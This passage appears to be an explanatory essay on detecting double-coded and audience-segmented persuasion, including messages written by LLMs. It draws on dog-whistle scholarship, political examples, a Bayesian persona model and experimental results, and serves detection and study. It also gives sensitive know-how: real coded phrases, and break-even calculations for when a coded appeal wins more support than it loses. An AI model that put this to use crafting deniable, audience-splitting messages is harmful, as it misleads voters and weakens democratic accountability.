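# Detecting AI-Written Persuasion That Says Different Things to Different Audiences

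## What double-coded and audience-segmented messages are

Persuasive messages can give different audiences different ideas of what the sender stands for, sometimes by design. A sender can write one text that some readers understand differently from the rest, or write several texts and choose who receives each. Politicians and advertisers did both long before computers could write prose. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text to interpret and write language, can now write these messages for them.

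Suppose a candidate for a town council writes in a leaflet, "I will look after the families who have put down roots here." Most residents read this as a pleasant remark about community. But a few hundred spent the previous year fighting a plan for a refugee hostel under the slogan "Roots First," and they read it as a promise to block the hostel. The leaflet is a double-coded message, a single text that carries an ordinary meaning for most readers and a further meaning for a particular audience. The readers who can recognize the further meaning are the in-group, and everyone else is the out-group. The candidate also has deniability, the ability to reject the second meaning credibly when challenged. If a reporter asks about the hostel, the candidate can say the sentence is about families.

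Now suppose a campaign wants a yes vote on a new tram line. It emails homeowners that the tram will raise the value of their houses, and it texts tenants that the tram will hold rents down. Neither message contains a code, and anybody could fully understand either one. The problem appears only when someone compares them. This is audience-segmented persuasion, which means sending different messages to different groups in support of the same goal.

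A real pair of this kind appeared in Britain's 2005 general election. *Under the Radar* (Fear, 2007), an Australia Institute paper on Australian political language, describes how Humphrey Malins, the Conservatives' shadow immigration minister, sent Asian voters a leaflet in Urdu about his strong record of helping visa applicants. White voters got a leaflet in English that promised to "substantially reduce" immigration. His opponent accused him of having a split personality. The two leaflets do not strictly contradict each other, since a politician can help people with their visas and still want fewer of them to come. Fear treats the episode as a dog whistle that went wrong, but "segmentation" is a better term, because studying the English leaflet, however closely, would not have revealed the Urdu one.

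Double-coded and segmented messages can serve the same purpose. *Dog-whistling and democracy* (Tillyris, 2023) compares coded appeals with "narrowcasting," in which politicians make incompatible pledges to opposing groups in separate speeches and through selected media, and finds coded appeals more efficient. A reader who knows the code can detect a double-coded message from its text alone, but detecting segmentation requires comparing the messages sent to different audiences.

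### What an evaluator has to show

An evaluator, meaning anyone whose task is to judge whether a message is of either kind, has to establish four things:

- Different audiences take away different things.
- The difference matters to their decision: some of them would vote, buy or act otherwise if they knew what the others had understood.
- At least one audience is unaware of the difference.
- The sender designed the difference or selected it, so that it is no accident.

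The last condition includes selection because a campaign may test twenty slogans and keep the one that persuades two groups in different ways, even if nobody planned a coded message.

Existing definitions cover most of this. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language* (2016), the philosopher Jennifer Saul adopts a definition from the linguist Kimberly Witten. The speaker intends two plausible interpretations, one of them a private message for a subset of the audience, and conceals that message so that the general audience does not know it exists. This definition includes difference, concealment and design, but not whether the difference matters. One of Saul's examples shows why that is a gap for anyone interested in persuasion. While watching Bugs Bunny with a small son, Saul noticed a reference to *Last Tango in Paris* that the makers had included for parents. The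 joke fits Witten's definition, but a child who misses it has not made any decision that the joke would have changed.

The four conditions also exclude much ordinary communication, such as tailoring. A charity may write to pensioners about loneliness and to students about volunteering, and neither group would change its mind after seeing the other's letter. The line is harder to draw with politicians. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Neil Malhotra* (2015) describes research by Malhotra, a political economist, who found that politicians can convince voters they are on the same side of an issue when the opposite may be true. A voter convinced this way decides based on a mistaken belief that the other version of the message would have corrected, so the tailoring has become segmentation.

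A vague message is equally unclear to everyone. Fear makes this point about doublespeak, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians, which confuses or annoys everyone who hears it. According to Fear, doublespeak becomes a dog whistle when it starts to mean different things to different audiences and some of those meanings are both divisive and deniable.

Jargon divides the audience openly. A patient who looks at a surgeon's notes knows there is something in them to ask about, while the out-group for a double-coded message thinks it has understood everything. An ironist normally wants people to see through the surface meaning and will admit the real one if asked. Irony can become double coding, however, when the sender tells outsiders it was a joke and lets insiders go on taking it seriously. A translation for lay readers drops detail but keeps the claim. If the patients' version of a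 drug leaflet omits a serious side effect that the doctors' version lists, the omission could change what patients decide, and "simplification" no longer describes it well.

Allusion is the hardest related device to distinguish from double-coding. At the 2004 Republican convention, President George W. Bush spoke of "hills to climb" and of seeing "the valley below," which recalls Moses looking out over the Promised Land. Bush's speechwriter, Michael Gerson, denied that such phrases were code. He argued that they were literary references that millions of Americans understood, and that a reference is not a plot just because some people miss it. This defense is fair, but whether it succeeds in a given case depends on whether the speaker counted on some listeners missing the reference and whether those listeners would have cared if they had caught it.

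Messages also commonly carry a coded meaning by accident. Saul's *Dogwhistles*, a short list of examples from Oxford University Press, includes the number 88, which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. But 88 on a sweatshirt may be the wearer's graduation year. People accused of dog-whistling usually deny intending it, as *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* observes, and sometimes they are right.

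### Where the term "dog whistle" comes from

A dog whistle makes a sound too high for people to hear. In 1988 Richard Morin, who directed polling at the *Washington Post*, wrote of a "Dog Whistle Effect" in surveys. Small changes in the wording of a question sometimes produced very different answers, because respondents heard something in it that the researchers who wrote it did not. Saul says this is apparently the first recorded use of the metaphor. Nobody in Morin's example was hiding anything.

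The columnist William Safire supposed that campaign workers picked up the phrase "dog whistle" from pollsters and gave it its present sense. Sources disagree about who did so first. Fear credits the Australians and dates the phrase's first appearance in print to March 1997. The *Columbia Journalism Review* language column *Dog whistle, dumpster fire* (2016) adds that the 1997 article attributed the phrase to Americans, though its author later felt fairly sure it was Australian. Word Histories' *meaning and origin of the political term 'dog whistle'* (2023) found an earlier Canadian use in an October 1995 *Ottawa Citizen* column, in which Jim Coyle described "special interest," a favorite expression of Ontario's premier, Mike Harris, as an all-purpose dog whistle for people fed up with feminists and minorities.

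The term "dog whistle" became common through Australian politics, though it may have begun elsewhere. In September 1997 Senator Cheryl Kernot accused Prime Minister John Howard of using innocuous-seeming words to "dog-whistle" to racists. Journalists used the term heavily around the 2001 federal election, when the treatment of asylum seekers was a central issue. It reached Britain in 2005. The Conservative leader, Michael Howard, had brought in the Australian strategist Lynton Crosby, and the party campaigned on the slogan "Are you thinking what we're thinking?" Some observers took the slogan as a signal to voters hostile to immigrants.

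British journalists began using the term more broadly almost at once. In April 2005 the *Observer*, as quoted by the English-usage website World Wide Words, wrote that the internet was making "dog-whistle" campaigning easier because Howard could use it to send groups such as anti-abortion campaigners messages that might repel most voters if broadcast normally. This describes sending a message to a narrow audience more than coding its wording. People have used the same term for both ideas ever since, and a detection method built for one can easily miss the other.

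A dog whistle in the strict sense is a double-coded political expression whose second meaning would lose the speaker support if everyone noticed it. The political scientist Bethany Albertson prefers the term "multivocal appeal," which covers any appeal with distinct meanings for different audiences, whether or not the second meaning is objectionable. *Can You Hear Me Now* (2018), a class blog, reproduces a passage in which Albertson quotes the scholar Bruce Lincoln on the "double-coded signals" Bush used to hide much of his religious message from outsiders.

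Scholars disagree about whether the term should imply disapproval. The sociologist Barry Hindess complained that Fear had included disapproval in the definition of the thing under study. The philosopher Carlos Santana defends a similar approach, arguing that some political doublespeak is harmless or even useful and that the term should cover only the harmful kind. Neutral terms are safer for detection because an evaluator can then establish what a message does before arguing about whether it is wrong. They also cover cases outside the usual accusation. Fear mentions Subaru advertisements from around 2000 that gay viewers, but not straight viewers, recognized as addressed to a gay audience. Tillyris cites a speech on the economy in which Barack Obama referred to American dreams "being deferred," a phrase that Black listeners knew from the poet Langston Hughes.

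Many people would defend Aesopian language, an old form of double coding. The nineteenth-century Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin coined the term, after Aesop's fables, for writing that disguised social criticism as innocent storytelling to get it past the tsar's censors. Writers continued to use the method under Soviet rule, including Lev Loseff, who later wrote a study of it. Aesopian writing can meet all four conditions. Readers and censors understand it differently, the difference matters greatly to the censor's decision, the censor does not notice it, and the author planned it. Similarly, anti-vaccination groups use carrot, cake and pizza emojis for vaccines, according to Oxford University Press, so that content moderators will overlook their posts. A detector that checked only for the form would treat the satirist and the anti-vaccination group alike.

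### The democratic objection and its reply

The political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward set out an influential objection to dog whistles in 2005. They imagine a conservative party that sends racists a coded message of encouragement, one that its traditional supporters would repudiate if they could hear it. The party wins, with half its voters choosing it for the coded racism and half for its traditionally decent policies on race. Goodin and Saward accept that the party has a mandate to rule, because all its voters voted for it to govern. But they argue that because it won votes with a dog whistle, it lacks a policy mandate, which is the authority to carry out a particular program on the ground that the voters endorsed it.

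Saul thinks the argument should go further. Some people vote on a single issue, such as abortion. If a party has sent different groups different messages about that issue, then those voters did not knowingly choose this government in any meaningful sense, and its mandate to rule is in doubt too. The same reasoning applies to segmented messages. If a majority voted for the tram, the council still would not know whether the town wanted higher house prices or lower rents.

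Tillyris replies that democratic politicians have to address their coalitions in parts, because they depend on groups whose aims conflict and each group judges a candidate partly by whether the candidate speaks its language. Few campaigns would survive being completely candid with all of them. Tillyris also doubts that there is a policy mandate to lose, and cites the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who argue that even landslides do not produce one. Goodin has similarly conceded that an ordinary manifesto is a mix of policies, no single one of which needs majority support. Tillyris even suggests that coded racism can be a lesser evil than open racism, which signals to minorities that they should be afraid and to bigots that their views are acceptable.

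This is a good answer to the objection that coded messages spoil an otherwise clear mandate, but it does less to excuse the concealment. A voter can read a whole grab-bag manifesto, dislike half of it and support the party anyway. The traditional supporters in Goodin and Saward's example never get that choice, and by Tillyris's own account, politicians need the code because some supporters would leave if they heard the message plainly. Tillyris grants that this makes even well-meant dog whistles morally disagreeable, but holds that politics sometimes requires them. No detection method can settle whether politics requires them, but it can at least find out whether anyone was unaware of the coded message.

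### Who the evaluators are and what they can see

An LLM writes in response to a prompt, the instruction that a user or a piece of software gives it. Model developers, independent testers, researchers, regulators and the platforms that carry the messages may all want to know whether a message is double-coded or one of a segmented set. Their evidence varies considerably. Besides the text, they may have delivery data, which record who received which version, and logs, which preserve the prompts and the model's replies.

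| Evaluator | Text | Delivery data | Prompts and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What its own model wrote | Rarely, since users send the text elsewhere | Yes, within its storage and privacy rules |
| Outside tester | What the model writes during the test | None | The tester's own prompts; real users' only if the developer shares them |
| Platform | What people post or advertise there | Yes, for its own service | Only if it also runs the model |
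| Researcher | Public messages | Whatever platforms release or volunteers hand over | Usually none from real users |
| Regulator | Public messages and complaints | Where the law lets it demand them | Where the law lets it demand them |

In the tram example, the developer might see one user ask for both versions but never learn whether anybody sent them. The platform might see the two versions go to homeowners and tenants without knowing that an LLM wrote either. If the campaign ran a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer would have no log. A homeowner who received a single email would have no second version to compare it with.

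None of these records shows what readers understood. An evaluator can guess from the text, but the direct way to find out is to give the message to people from both audiences and ask them.

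## How one text carries two meanings

Asking readers what a message means reveals only the meanings they can report. Some double-coded messages work because part of the audience recognizes a phrase, and those readers can usually explain it. Others influence people who don't notice a second meaning, or mainly signal what sort of person is speaking.

### Phrases that only insiders recognize

George W. Bush made a point of opposing *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no Black person, free or enslaved, could be a US citizen. This baffled many listeners, who assumed that any modern politician opposes slavery. Opponents of abortion heard a message about *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion rights. Saul explains that right-wing commentators often bring up *Dred Scott* when they discuss abortion. Some cite it as a bad decision that, like *Roe*, needed overturning.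 Others compare the law's refusal to recognize enslaved people as persons with its treatment of fetuses. Bush could therefore tell abortion opponents that *Roe* should be overturned without revealing this to other listeners.

Saul is unsure how the code works. It may be a simple allusion, or listeners may reason that everybody opposes *Dred Scott*, that the remark is therefore irrelevant, and that Bush must mean something else. Philosophers call a meaning inferred this way a conversational implicature. In *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, lecture slides that draw on joint work with the linguist Robert Henderson, McCready (2020) objects that the second explanation fits the wrong audience. The remark seems irrelevant only to people who do not know the code, so they are the ones who should look for a hidden meaning. Abortion opponents do not need to infer anything, because they normally talk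 about abortion this way.

The objection seems right, and it suggests a clue for evaluators. A remark that makes little sense on its ordinary reading may be meant for somebody else. But a well-made code does not leave this clue. According to Oxford University Press, Nazis in Austria post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favorite food, on Hitler's birthday. Other people see a plate of dumplings, as would an evaluator who had the picture without the date.

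A philosopher speaking at the Australian National University distinguishes "sense codes," which have an innocent meaning that most people know, from "nonsense codes," which look meaningless to outsiders. The dumplings are a sense code, while an unexplained string of digits in a profile would be a nonsense code. The speaker argues that only sense codes can recruit new insiders. One likely reason is that people can repeat an ordinary-looking phrase before they learn what else it means.

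Ordinary words acquire second meanings by several routes. Boholm, Rönnerstrand and colleagues (2024), in *Can political dogwhistles be predicted by distributional methods*, describe four Swedish examples:

- *Förortsgäng*, "suburban gang," means an immigrant gang to insiders. The place stands in for the people who live there.
- *Återvandring*, "re-migration," suggests a voluntary return to most readers and deportation to insiders.
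- *Berika*, "enrich," began as a sarcastic answer to people who praised multiculturalism. Insiders use it for crime and destruction by immigrants.
- *Globalist* can refer to Jews, to opponents of nationalism or to elites, depending on who is using it.

The last example is hard to judge because an evaluator may know that a word has a coded use and still not know which message the writer was sending.

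### Associations that voters do not notice

In the 1988 presidential race, George H. W. Bush's campaign attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a program that gave prisoners temporary leave. An advertisement described how one of them, Willie Horton, had raped a woman and stabbed her partner in their home. It never mentioned race, but it showed Horton's photograph, and Horton is Black. Dukakis, who had been well ahead in the polls, began to fall. Late in the campaign, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Many commentators scoffed, but Dukakis started to recover.

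Saul draws on political scientist Tali Mendelberg's study of the campaign. By 1988 most white voters rejected open racism, but many held what psychologists call racial resentment, which includes the beliefs that Black Americans no longer face much discrimination and are mainly to blame for their own disadvantages. Mendelberg argues that the advertisement made this resentment influence people's votes without their realizing it, and that they began to check their reactions when Jackson raised the subject of race.

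Poll movements are weak evidence for this, as Saul concedes, because many things happen in a campaign. The survey data are stronger evidence. The more voters had seen of the advertisement, the more strongly racial resentment predicted support for Bush, although the level of resentment did not change. This relationship began to weaken after Jackson spoke. Nobody controlled who saw what in this real campaign, but Mendelberg's experiments support the same conclusion.

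Saul calls the Horton advertisement a covert dog whistle, because even the voters it moved did not notice how it worked. The *Dred Scott* remark is an overt one because its intended audience recognized it, even though it was a secret code to everyone else. A covert dog whistle makes an attitude that people already hold affect a decision, without needing to communicate any particular statement. It stops working if they recognize that somebody intended that effect. Saul compares it to deception, which also fails when the victim sees the intention.

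Another possible explanation is that the advertisement changed the unspoken rules about what voters may take into account. Saul builds this explanation from work by the philosophers Rae Langton and Mary Kate McGowan, but doubts it because of how voters reacted after Jackson spoke. People who have absorbed another country's habits about personal space usually keep them after a friend points them out, but voters who learned that race might be affecting their choice behaved more like people who had caught themselves doing something wrong.

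An evaluator therefore has to look for a covert dog whistle by comparing people's decisions with and without the cue, and by checking whether the cue makes their existing attitudes influence those decisions more. Asking people to translate the cue cannot reveal it.

### Signals of who the speaker is

During an online question session in 2016, Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, complained that the agencies that test medical products had ties to "big pharma and the chemical industry." She also said that vaccines work, but people across the internet accused her of opposing vaccination. McCready explains that "big pharma" means large drug companies, but the phrase is most common among vaccine opponents and enthusiasts for alternative medicine, so some listeners concluded that Stein was one of them.

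McCready calls this an identifying dog whistle. Everybody gets the same message about the world, but some listeners also learn about the speaker's persona, the kind of person the speaker appears to be. Saul compares the effect to a regional accent that makes an audience feel at home, except that outsiders cannot hear it. Fundamentalist Christians who heard George W. Bush borrow a phrase from a hymn may have learned only that he talked as they did.

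An enriching dog whistle also changes what the sentence is about. In 2014 Representative Paul Ryan spoke on the radio of "this tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular," and of generations of men who did not think about working. Representative Barbara Lee called this a "thinly veiled racial attack." In McCready's analysis, listeners reach the racial meaning by first forming a view of what kind of politician Ryan is, then using that view to interpret "inner cities" as Black neighborhoods. The second step is difficult for listeners who have not taken the first.

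Revealing a persona can win votes even when the speaker has promised nothing. McCready explains this by distinguishing trust from reliability. A reliable person consistently tells the truth, while a trustworthy one acts in ways that further your interests, and people often judge trustworthiness by whether the other person resembles them. A voter who cares mainly about what a politician will do in office could then rationally support one who often says false things. If so, correcting the falsehoods will not reduce the politician's support much. McCready suggests instead showing that the persona is insincere.

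The Stein case also shows how the inference can go wrong. Stein's use of "big pharma" was evidence about her views, but so was her statement that vaccines work, and listeners had to weigh the two.

### Speakers who do not know the code

Saul also distinguishes between intentional and unintentional dog whistles. Suppose a left-wing candidate in a debate hears a right-wing opponent denounce the *Dred Scott* decision. The left-wing candidate doesn't know that this signals opposition to abortion, worries about seeming soft on slavery, and denounces the decision too. Abortion opponents may think both candidates are on their side.

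This example is imaginary, but the Horton case is a real one. The original advertisement ran only briefly and in a small area. Most people saw it because television news kept replaying it in reports about crime or negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles" and does not hold the reporters responsible for the original.

| | Speaker intends the second effect | Speaker does not intend it |
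|---|---|---|
| **Overt:** the in-group recognizes the code | Bush denounces *Dred Scott* | A rival copies the remark without knowing the code |
| **Covert:** the people it influences do not notice | The Horton advertisement | Reporters replay the advertisement |

Unintentional cases can involve ordinary language. In the 1980s, Republicans worked to associate government spending with racial minorities. Saul argues that they succeeded so well that the phrase "government spending" can now activate racial attitudes on its own, and cites an advertising experiment as evidence. If this is correct, a word list that included the phrase would flag nearly every speech about a budget.

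Scholars disagree about whether unwitting repetition should count as dog whistling. Saul counts it if it has the same effect as deliberate use. Witten, in *The definition and typological model of a dogwhistle*, requires the speaker to have designed the second meaning, though the intent may be "conscious or subconscious." Witten also distinguishes successfully building a dog whistle from getting the audience to hear it. This distinction helps evaluators because the wording is evidence of how someone built a message and readers' responses are evidence of how they received it. But speakers who know the code and speakers who do not can produce identical sentences, and so can an LLM that has picked up the phrase from its training text, whether or not an AI system can mean anything.

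### Whether the second meaning belongs to the words

The philosopher Jason Stanley argues that repeated association can make the second content part of a word's conventional meaning. In a passage that Saul quotes from *How Propaganda Works* (2015), Stanley says that when news media repeatedly connect images of urban Black people with the word "welfare," the word comes to convey that Black people are lazy. Stanley classes this as "not-at-issue" content, which enters a conversation without being put up for discussion. For example, if a colleague says "My wife likes that restaurant too," everyone accepts that the colleague has a wife and keeps talking about the restaurant. Stanley adds that the extra content comes with every use of "welfare" and that a speaker cannot cancel it.

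If Stanley is right, an evaluator's job is fairly easy. The second meaning would be in the word itself, so a good enough dictionary would list it, and an evaluator could find the message by finding the word.

McCready offers two arguments against this. The first is that nobody fully understands the slur "kraut" without knowing that it insults Germans, whereas many people understand "welfare" without knowing its racial association, and a dog whistle depends on such people. The second argument is a test based on denial. Someone who calls Angela Merkel a kraut and then claims to have nothing against Germans sounds incoherent, but someone who says that a friend is on welfare and then denies having anything against social programs sounds sensible.

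A defender of Stanley could answer that insiders speak a slightly different dialect, in which "welfare" has an extra meaning. McCready replies that insiders would then use the word this way among themselves, but they don't need a code in private. This reply is not very convincing, because McCready also notes that abortion opponents bring up *Dred Scott* with each other all the time. And neo-Nazis do seem to have a fixed second meaning for 88, so the dialect answer may be right for some codes even if it is wrong for "welfare."

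Saul's objections rely more on how people respond. If a Black speaker told a left-wing Black audience that welfare supported the speaker's mother through an engineering degree that ended the family's poverty, the word "welfare" would hardly insult anyone. Likewise, adding "inner city" to a survey question about prisons pushed racially conservative and racially liberal people in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if the phrase always conveys the same insult.

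At the other extreme, the philosopher Justin Khoo holds that the words have no special second meaning. A listener who already believes that inner-city neighborhoods are Black neighborhoods will take a claim about the first as a claim about the second. This explains why speakers can deny the racial meaning, since the listener supplied the extra belief. It also implies that any phrase with the same ordinary meaning should work equally well. McCready says that this is false, because "downtown neighborhoods" and "assistance to the poor" do not have the effects of "inner city" and "welfare." (The first of these is not much of a synonym, since plenty of downtowns are expensive. But the general point is plausible.)

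Henderson and McCready take a position in between. They argue that particular phrases matter because listeners associate them with particular kinds of speaker, but that this association is evidence about the speaker and not part of the dictionary meaning. An evaluator could check two predictions of this account. Replacing the phrase with a plain synonym should remove most of the second meaning, whereas on Khoo's account the second meaning should survive. The phrase should also be much more common among one group of speakers than among others.

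An evaluator has to look outside the text to learn who uses a phrase. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) compared two Swedish discussion forums. "Globalist" appeared about 48 times per million words on Flashback, which has a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, and about 2.5 times per million on Familjeliv, which focuses on family life. Some of that gap probably reflects the topics people discuss on each forum, so it does not measure coded use directly.

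### The persona account as Bayes' rule

Henderson and McCready describe the listener's inference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If *p* is a persona and *m* is a message, then

P(*p* | *m*) is proportional to P(*p*) × P(*m* | *p*).

How likely a persona seems after a message depends on how likely it seemed before, multiplied by P(*m* | *p*), the probability that someone with that persona would send that message. An earlier model by the linguist Heather Burnett treated an expression's social meaning as the same for everyone. Henderson and McCready let listeners disagree about P(*m* | *p*), which is why the same message can lead them to different conclusions about the speaker.

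Here is an example with illustrative numbers. Two listeners hear a candidate use a phrase, and both start with a 0.20 probability that the candidate sympathizes with a certain movement. The insider knows the movement's vocabulary, and thinks that a sympathizer would use the phrase with probability 0.30 and anyone else with probability 0.02. The insider's new belief is

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.060 / 0.076 ≈ 0.79.

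The outsider thinks sympathizers and others are equally likely to use the phrase, say with probability 0.05. The outsider's new belief is then 0.010 / 0.050 = 0.20, the same as before. Both listeners heard the same words and reasoned correctly, and they differ only in what they know about who uses the phrase.

The speaker's record matters too. If the candidate has opposed the movement for years, the insider's belief might start at 0.02 instead of 0.20, and the same phrase would raise it only to about 0.23. An evaluator with an anonymous text lacks this starting point and so cannot say how much an insider would conclude from the text.

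The phrase also becomes less informative if other people start using it innocently, even if no outsider ever learns its coded meaning. Suppose non-sympathizers now use it with probability 0.20 instead of 0.02. An insider whose belief starts at 0.20 will then reach only about 0.27.

The model also helps explain deniability. Even in the original example, the insider allows a 21% chance that the candidate is not a sympathizer. That doubt may be small enough to win the insider's vote, but it lets the candidate plausibly deny being a sympathizer when speaking to a reporter. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes the *Dred Scott* remark as insinuation, in which a speaker wants some listeners to recognize a message but keeps it off the conversational record, and so has no obligation to defend it. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that the same feature links dog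 whistles to two other devices. One is the racial figleaf, a remark that provides cover for something that would otherwise look racist. The other is the generic stereotype, a claim about a group that does not specify how many members it applies to.

An evaluator learns very little from a sender's denial, because senders who used a code deliberately and senders who never knew it existed both have every reason to deny using it.

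### When a coded phrase pays

McCready's model also covers how a speaker chooses a phrase. For each listener, the speaker considers how likely that listener is to infer each persona, how much the speaker wants to present it, and how much the listener would approve of it. The value of a phrase is the sum of the results over the whole audience. A speaker with a single listener has no reason to use a code. A dog whistle becomes useful when some listeners would welcome the persona and others would dislike it but will not recognize it.

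*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (2024), by the computational linguist Asad Sayeed and colleagues, analyzes this choice with two terms from medical testing. A dog whistle's sensitivity is the share of the in-group that gets the second meaning, and its specificity is the share of the out-group that does not. The sender wants both to be high, but if more insiders learn a phrase through publicity, outsiders will probably learn it too.

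In another illustrative case, an audience of 1,000 has 150 insiders (15%) and 850 outsiders. All the insiders understand the phrase, and support for the sender among them rises by 10 percentage points, a gain of 15 supporters. Support falls by 20 percentage points among outsiders who decode the phrase and does not change among the other outsiders. The number of supporters the sender loses therefore depends on how many outsiders decode it.

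| Outsiders who decode the phrase | Supporters gained | Supporters lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | +15 |
| 5% | 15 | 8.5 | +6.5 |
| 8.8% | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20% | 15 | 34 | −19 |

The phrase therefore pays until about 9% of outsiders decode it. In general, the break-even point is

(insiders' share × their gain in support) / (outsiders' share × the loss among those who decode).

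In this example, the break-even point is (0.15 × 0.10) / (0.85 × 0.20), or about 8.8%. If only half the insiders recognized the phrase, the gain would halve and the break-even point would fall to about 4.4%. It would also fall to about 4.4% if outsiders who decoded the phrase were twice as angry.

In real audiences, some outsiders may decode the phrase and like it, and insiders may stay home or vote for someone else anyway. Outsiders also differ in how much harm they can do. Sayeed and colleagues treat "hostile" out-groups separately. For example, a journalist or rival campaign that knows the code has little effect on total support by withdrawing its own, but can explain the phrase to thousands of others.

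### Why senders move to new phrases

This trade-off gives a dog whistle something like a life cycle. At first, few people in either group know the second meaning, so the phrase is safe but wins little support. It becomes more valuable as insiders learn it. If outsiders then learn it too, the support it loses catches up with the support it gains, and the speaker's denials become harder to believe. Sayeed and colleagues call this cycle idealized, and real phrases may not go through every stage.

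In a talk abstract, Sayeed cites "inner city" as a dog whistle that declined because too much of the public caught on. Lee's response to Ryan fits this history. But in 2018 Saul still treated the phrase as one politicians could use safely. Both views may be partly right, since a phrase can be useless in front of political reporters and still work on people who don't follow politics closely.

Exposure of a coded phrase gives the sender a reason to replace it. Exposure can be even more damaging for a covert dog whistle, since the people it was supposed to influence may begin to resist it. At first, almost no outsiders can decode a new phrase, and the sender can truthfully say that it appears on no list of known codes. But insiders have to learn the new phrase too, so it is easier to borrow one they already use among themselves than to invent one. Because senders can replace exposed phrases,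 lists of known codes will tend to lag behind use, and detecting new phrases is a separate problem for evaluators.

Lee Atwater, the Republican strategist behind the Horton advertisement, described one long series of replacements in an interview that Saul quotes. In 1954, Atwater said, a politician could repeat a racial slur. By 1968 the slur backfired, so politicians talked about "forced busing" and "states' rights", and later about cutting taxes. In this case everyone had always understood the old language, but public norms changed and using it did politicians too much harm.

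The Swedish forum study offers some evidence about where replacement phrases come from. Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues tracked "re-migration," "enrich" and "globalist" from 2010 to 2024. For each quarter, they measured how closely the contexts of each word matched its in-group meaning. Changes in this measure on Flashback helped predict later changes on Familjeliv, but not the reverse, as one would expect if codes start among committed insiders and spread outward. However, the results only partly supported the researchers' hypotheses, and the data from Familjeliv are sparse. "Globalist" appeared there just 122 times, and the researchers had to fill in values for quarters in which it did not appear. Both forums could also have taken the words from somewhere else, with Flashback getting them first.

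Extremist vocabulary can also enter mainstream speech with its original in-group meaning intact, a process Benzoni (2026) calls "lexical laundering" in the paper *Lexical laundering*. Some people who repeat the words may not know that meaning, which would make them amplifiers in Saul's sense.

Finally, a sender may stop using codes altogether. In a 2022 seminar, McCready considered when speakers abandon dog whistles for direct signals, and linked this to listeners who search for codes so hard that their suspicion damages social cohesion. In the break-even example, the sender would have little reason to hide the message if outsiders who understood the phrase withdrew less than about 0.018 of their support, instead of 0.20, because the sender would then come out ahead even if every outsider understood it.

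## What experiments show about coded appeals

A sender considering a coded appeal needs to know how much support it will win among insiders and lose among everyone else. Albertson measured both in two experiments on religious language, published in 2015. The experiments are an unusually direct test of a double-coded message because an in-group and an out-group judged the same speech.

### A hymn in a campaign speech

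Participants watched a video of Mike Reynolds, a fictional candidate for Congress. He praised Americans who visit prisoners, shelter battered women and keep lonely seniors company, and said that such work sometimes deserves federal help. Only the last sentence differed between versions. In the coded version, which Albertson adapted from George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address, Reynolds said there was "wonder-working power" in the goodness and idealism of the American people. The phrase comes from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood." Another version had an openly religious line instead, and a control version had no religious content.

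The in-group was a national sample of 402 Pentecostals, members of a fast-growing Protestant movement. To check that Pentecostals would know the hymn, Albertson's study included calls to ten Pentecostal churches, made under the pretense of tracing the use of hymns for a school project. Five churches agreed to answer, and all five knew it. Their answers about two other hymns varied, so they were probably not just saying yes to everything. The out-group was a general sample of 783 people. Albertson's main analysis covers the Pentecostals who knew the phrase and the members of the general sample who did not.

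Everyone rated Reynolds on five-point scales, where 5 is the most favorable first impression or the greatest likelihood of voting for the candidate.

| Average rating | Coded | Openly religious | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals, first impression | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Pentecostals, vote intention | 3.51 | 3.42 | 3.27 |
| General sample, first impression | 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
| General sample, vote intention | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.35 |

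Among Pentecostals, the hymn phrase raised first impressions by 0.47 points over the control, and the openly religious line by 0.26. The coded phrase's advantage is a little surprising, since these listeners would have welcomed either. McCready's persona account could explain it. Any politician can mention God, but few people outside these churches would quote that hymn, so the hymn is better evidence about the speaker. The gap may also be due to chance, since the published tests compare all three versions at once.

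In the general sample, the open line lowered first impressions by 0.22 points and vote intention by 0.32. The coded line hardly affected first impressions (down 0.05), but vote intention was 0.14 lower than in the control. The coded line therefore reduced support much less than the open one, though it is less clear whether it reduced support at all.

The evidence for an effect on Pentecostals' votes is also weaker than the evidence for an effect on their impressions. Even among those who knew the phrase, the differences in vote intention just missed statistical significance (*p* = .06). When Albertson added the Pentecostals who did not know it, the result for first impressions held up, but the result for votes became much weaker (*p* = .14). Some weakening is expected if the phrase works only on people who recognize it. In the full general sample, the effect on votes stayed strong, but the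 effect on first impressions became only marginally significant (*p* < .10).

These averages allow a rough break-even calculation. A line pays when insiders' share of the audience exceeds

loss among outsiders / (gain among insiders + loss among outsiders).

To break even on vote intention, the coded line needs an audience that is about 37% insiders (0.14 / (0.24 + 0.14)), and the open line needs about 68%. For first impressions, the break-even shares are about 10% and 46%. These calculations assume that a point on the scale is equally valuable whoever gives it, and that the 0.14 loss is real. If that loss is just noise, the coded line produces a net gain with any number of insiders.

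Albertson also found that dislike of the open line in the general sample depended on whether people thought politicians already express too much religious faith. Being Christian or Protestant did not explain it. Fewer than 3% of the Pentecostals thought politicians express too much faith, and 85% thought there was too little religion in politics. An evaluator who had sorted readers by denomination alone would therefore have misidentified the out-group, because many Christians are also put off by politicians who preach.

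### Signals that outsiders can hear

People used to being the subject of racial codes often learn to recognize them. *White by Another Name?* (2024), by the psychologists Rosemary Al-Kire, Clara Wilkins and colleagues, reports four experiments on whether a politician who complains of bias against Christians also signals loyalty to white people. The participants were 4,307 American Christians, some white and some Black.

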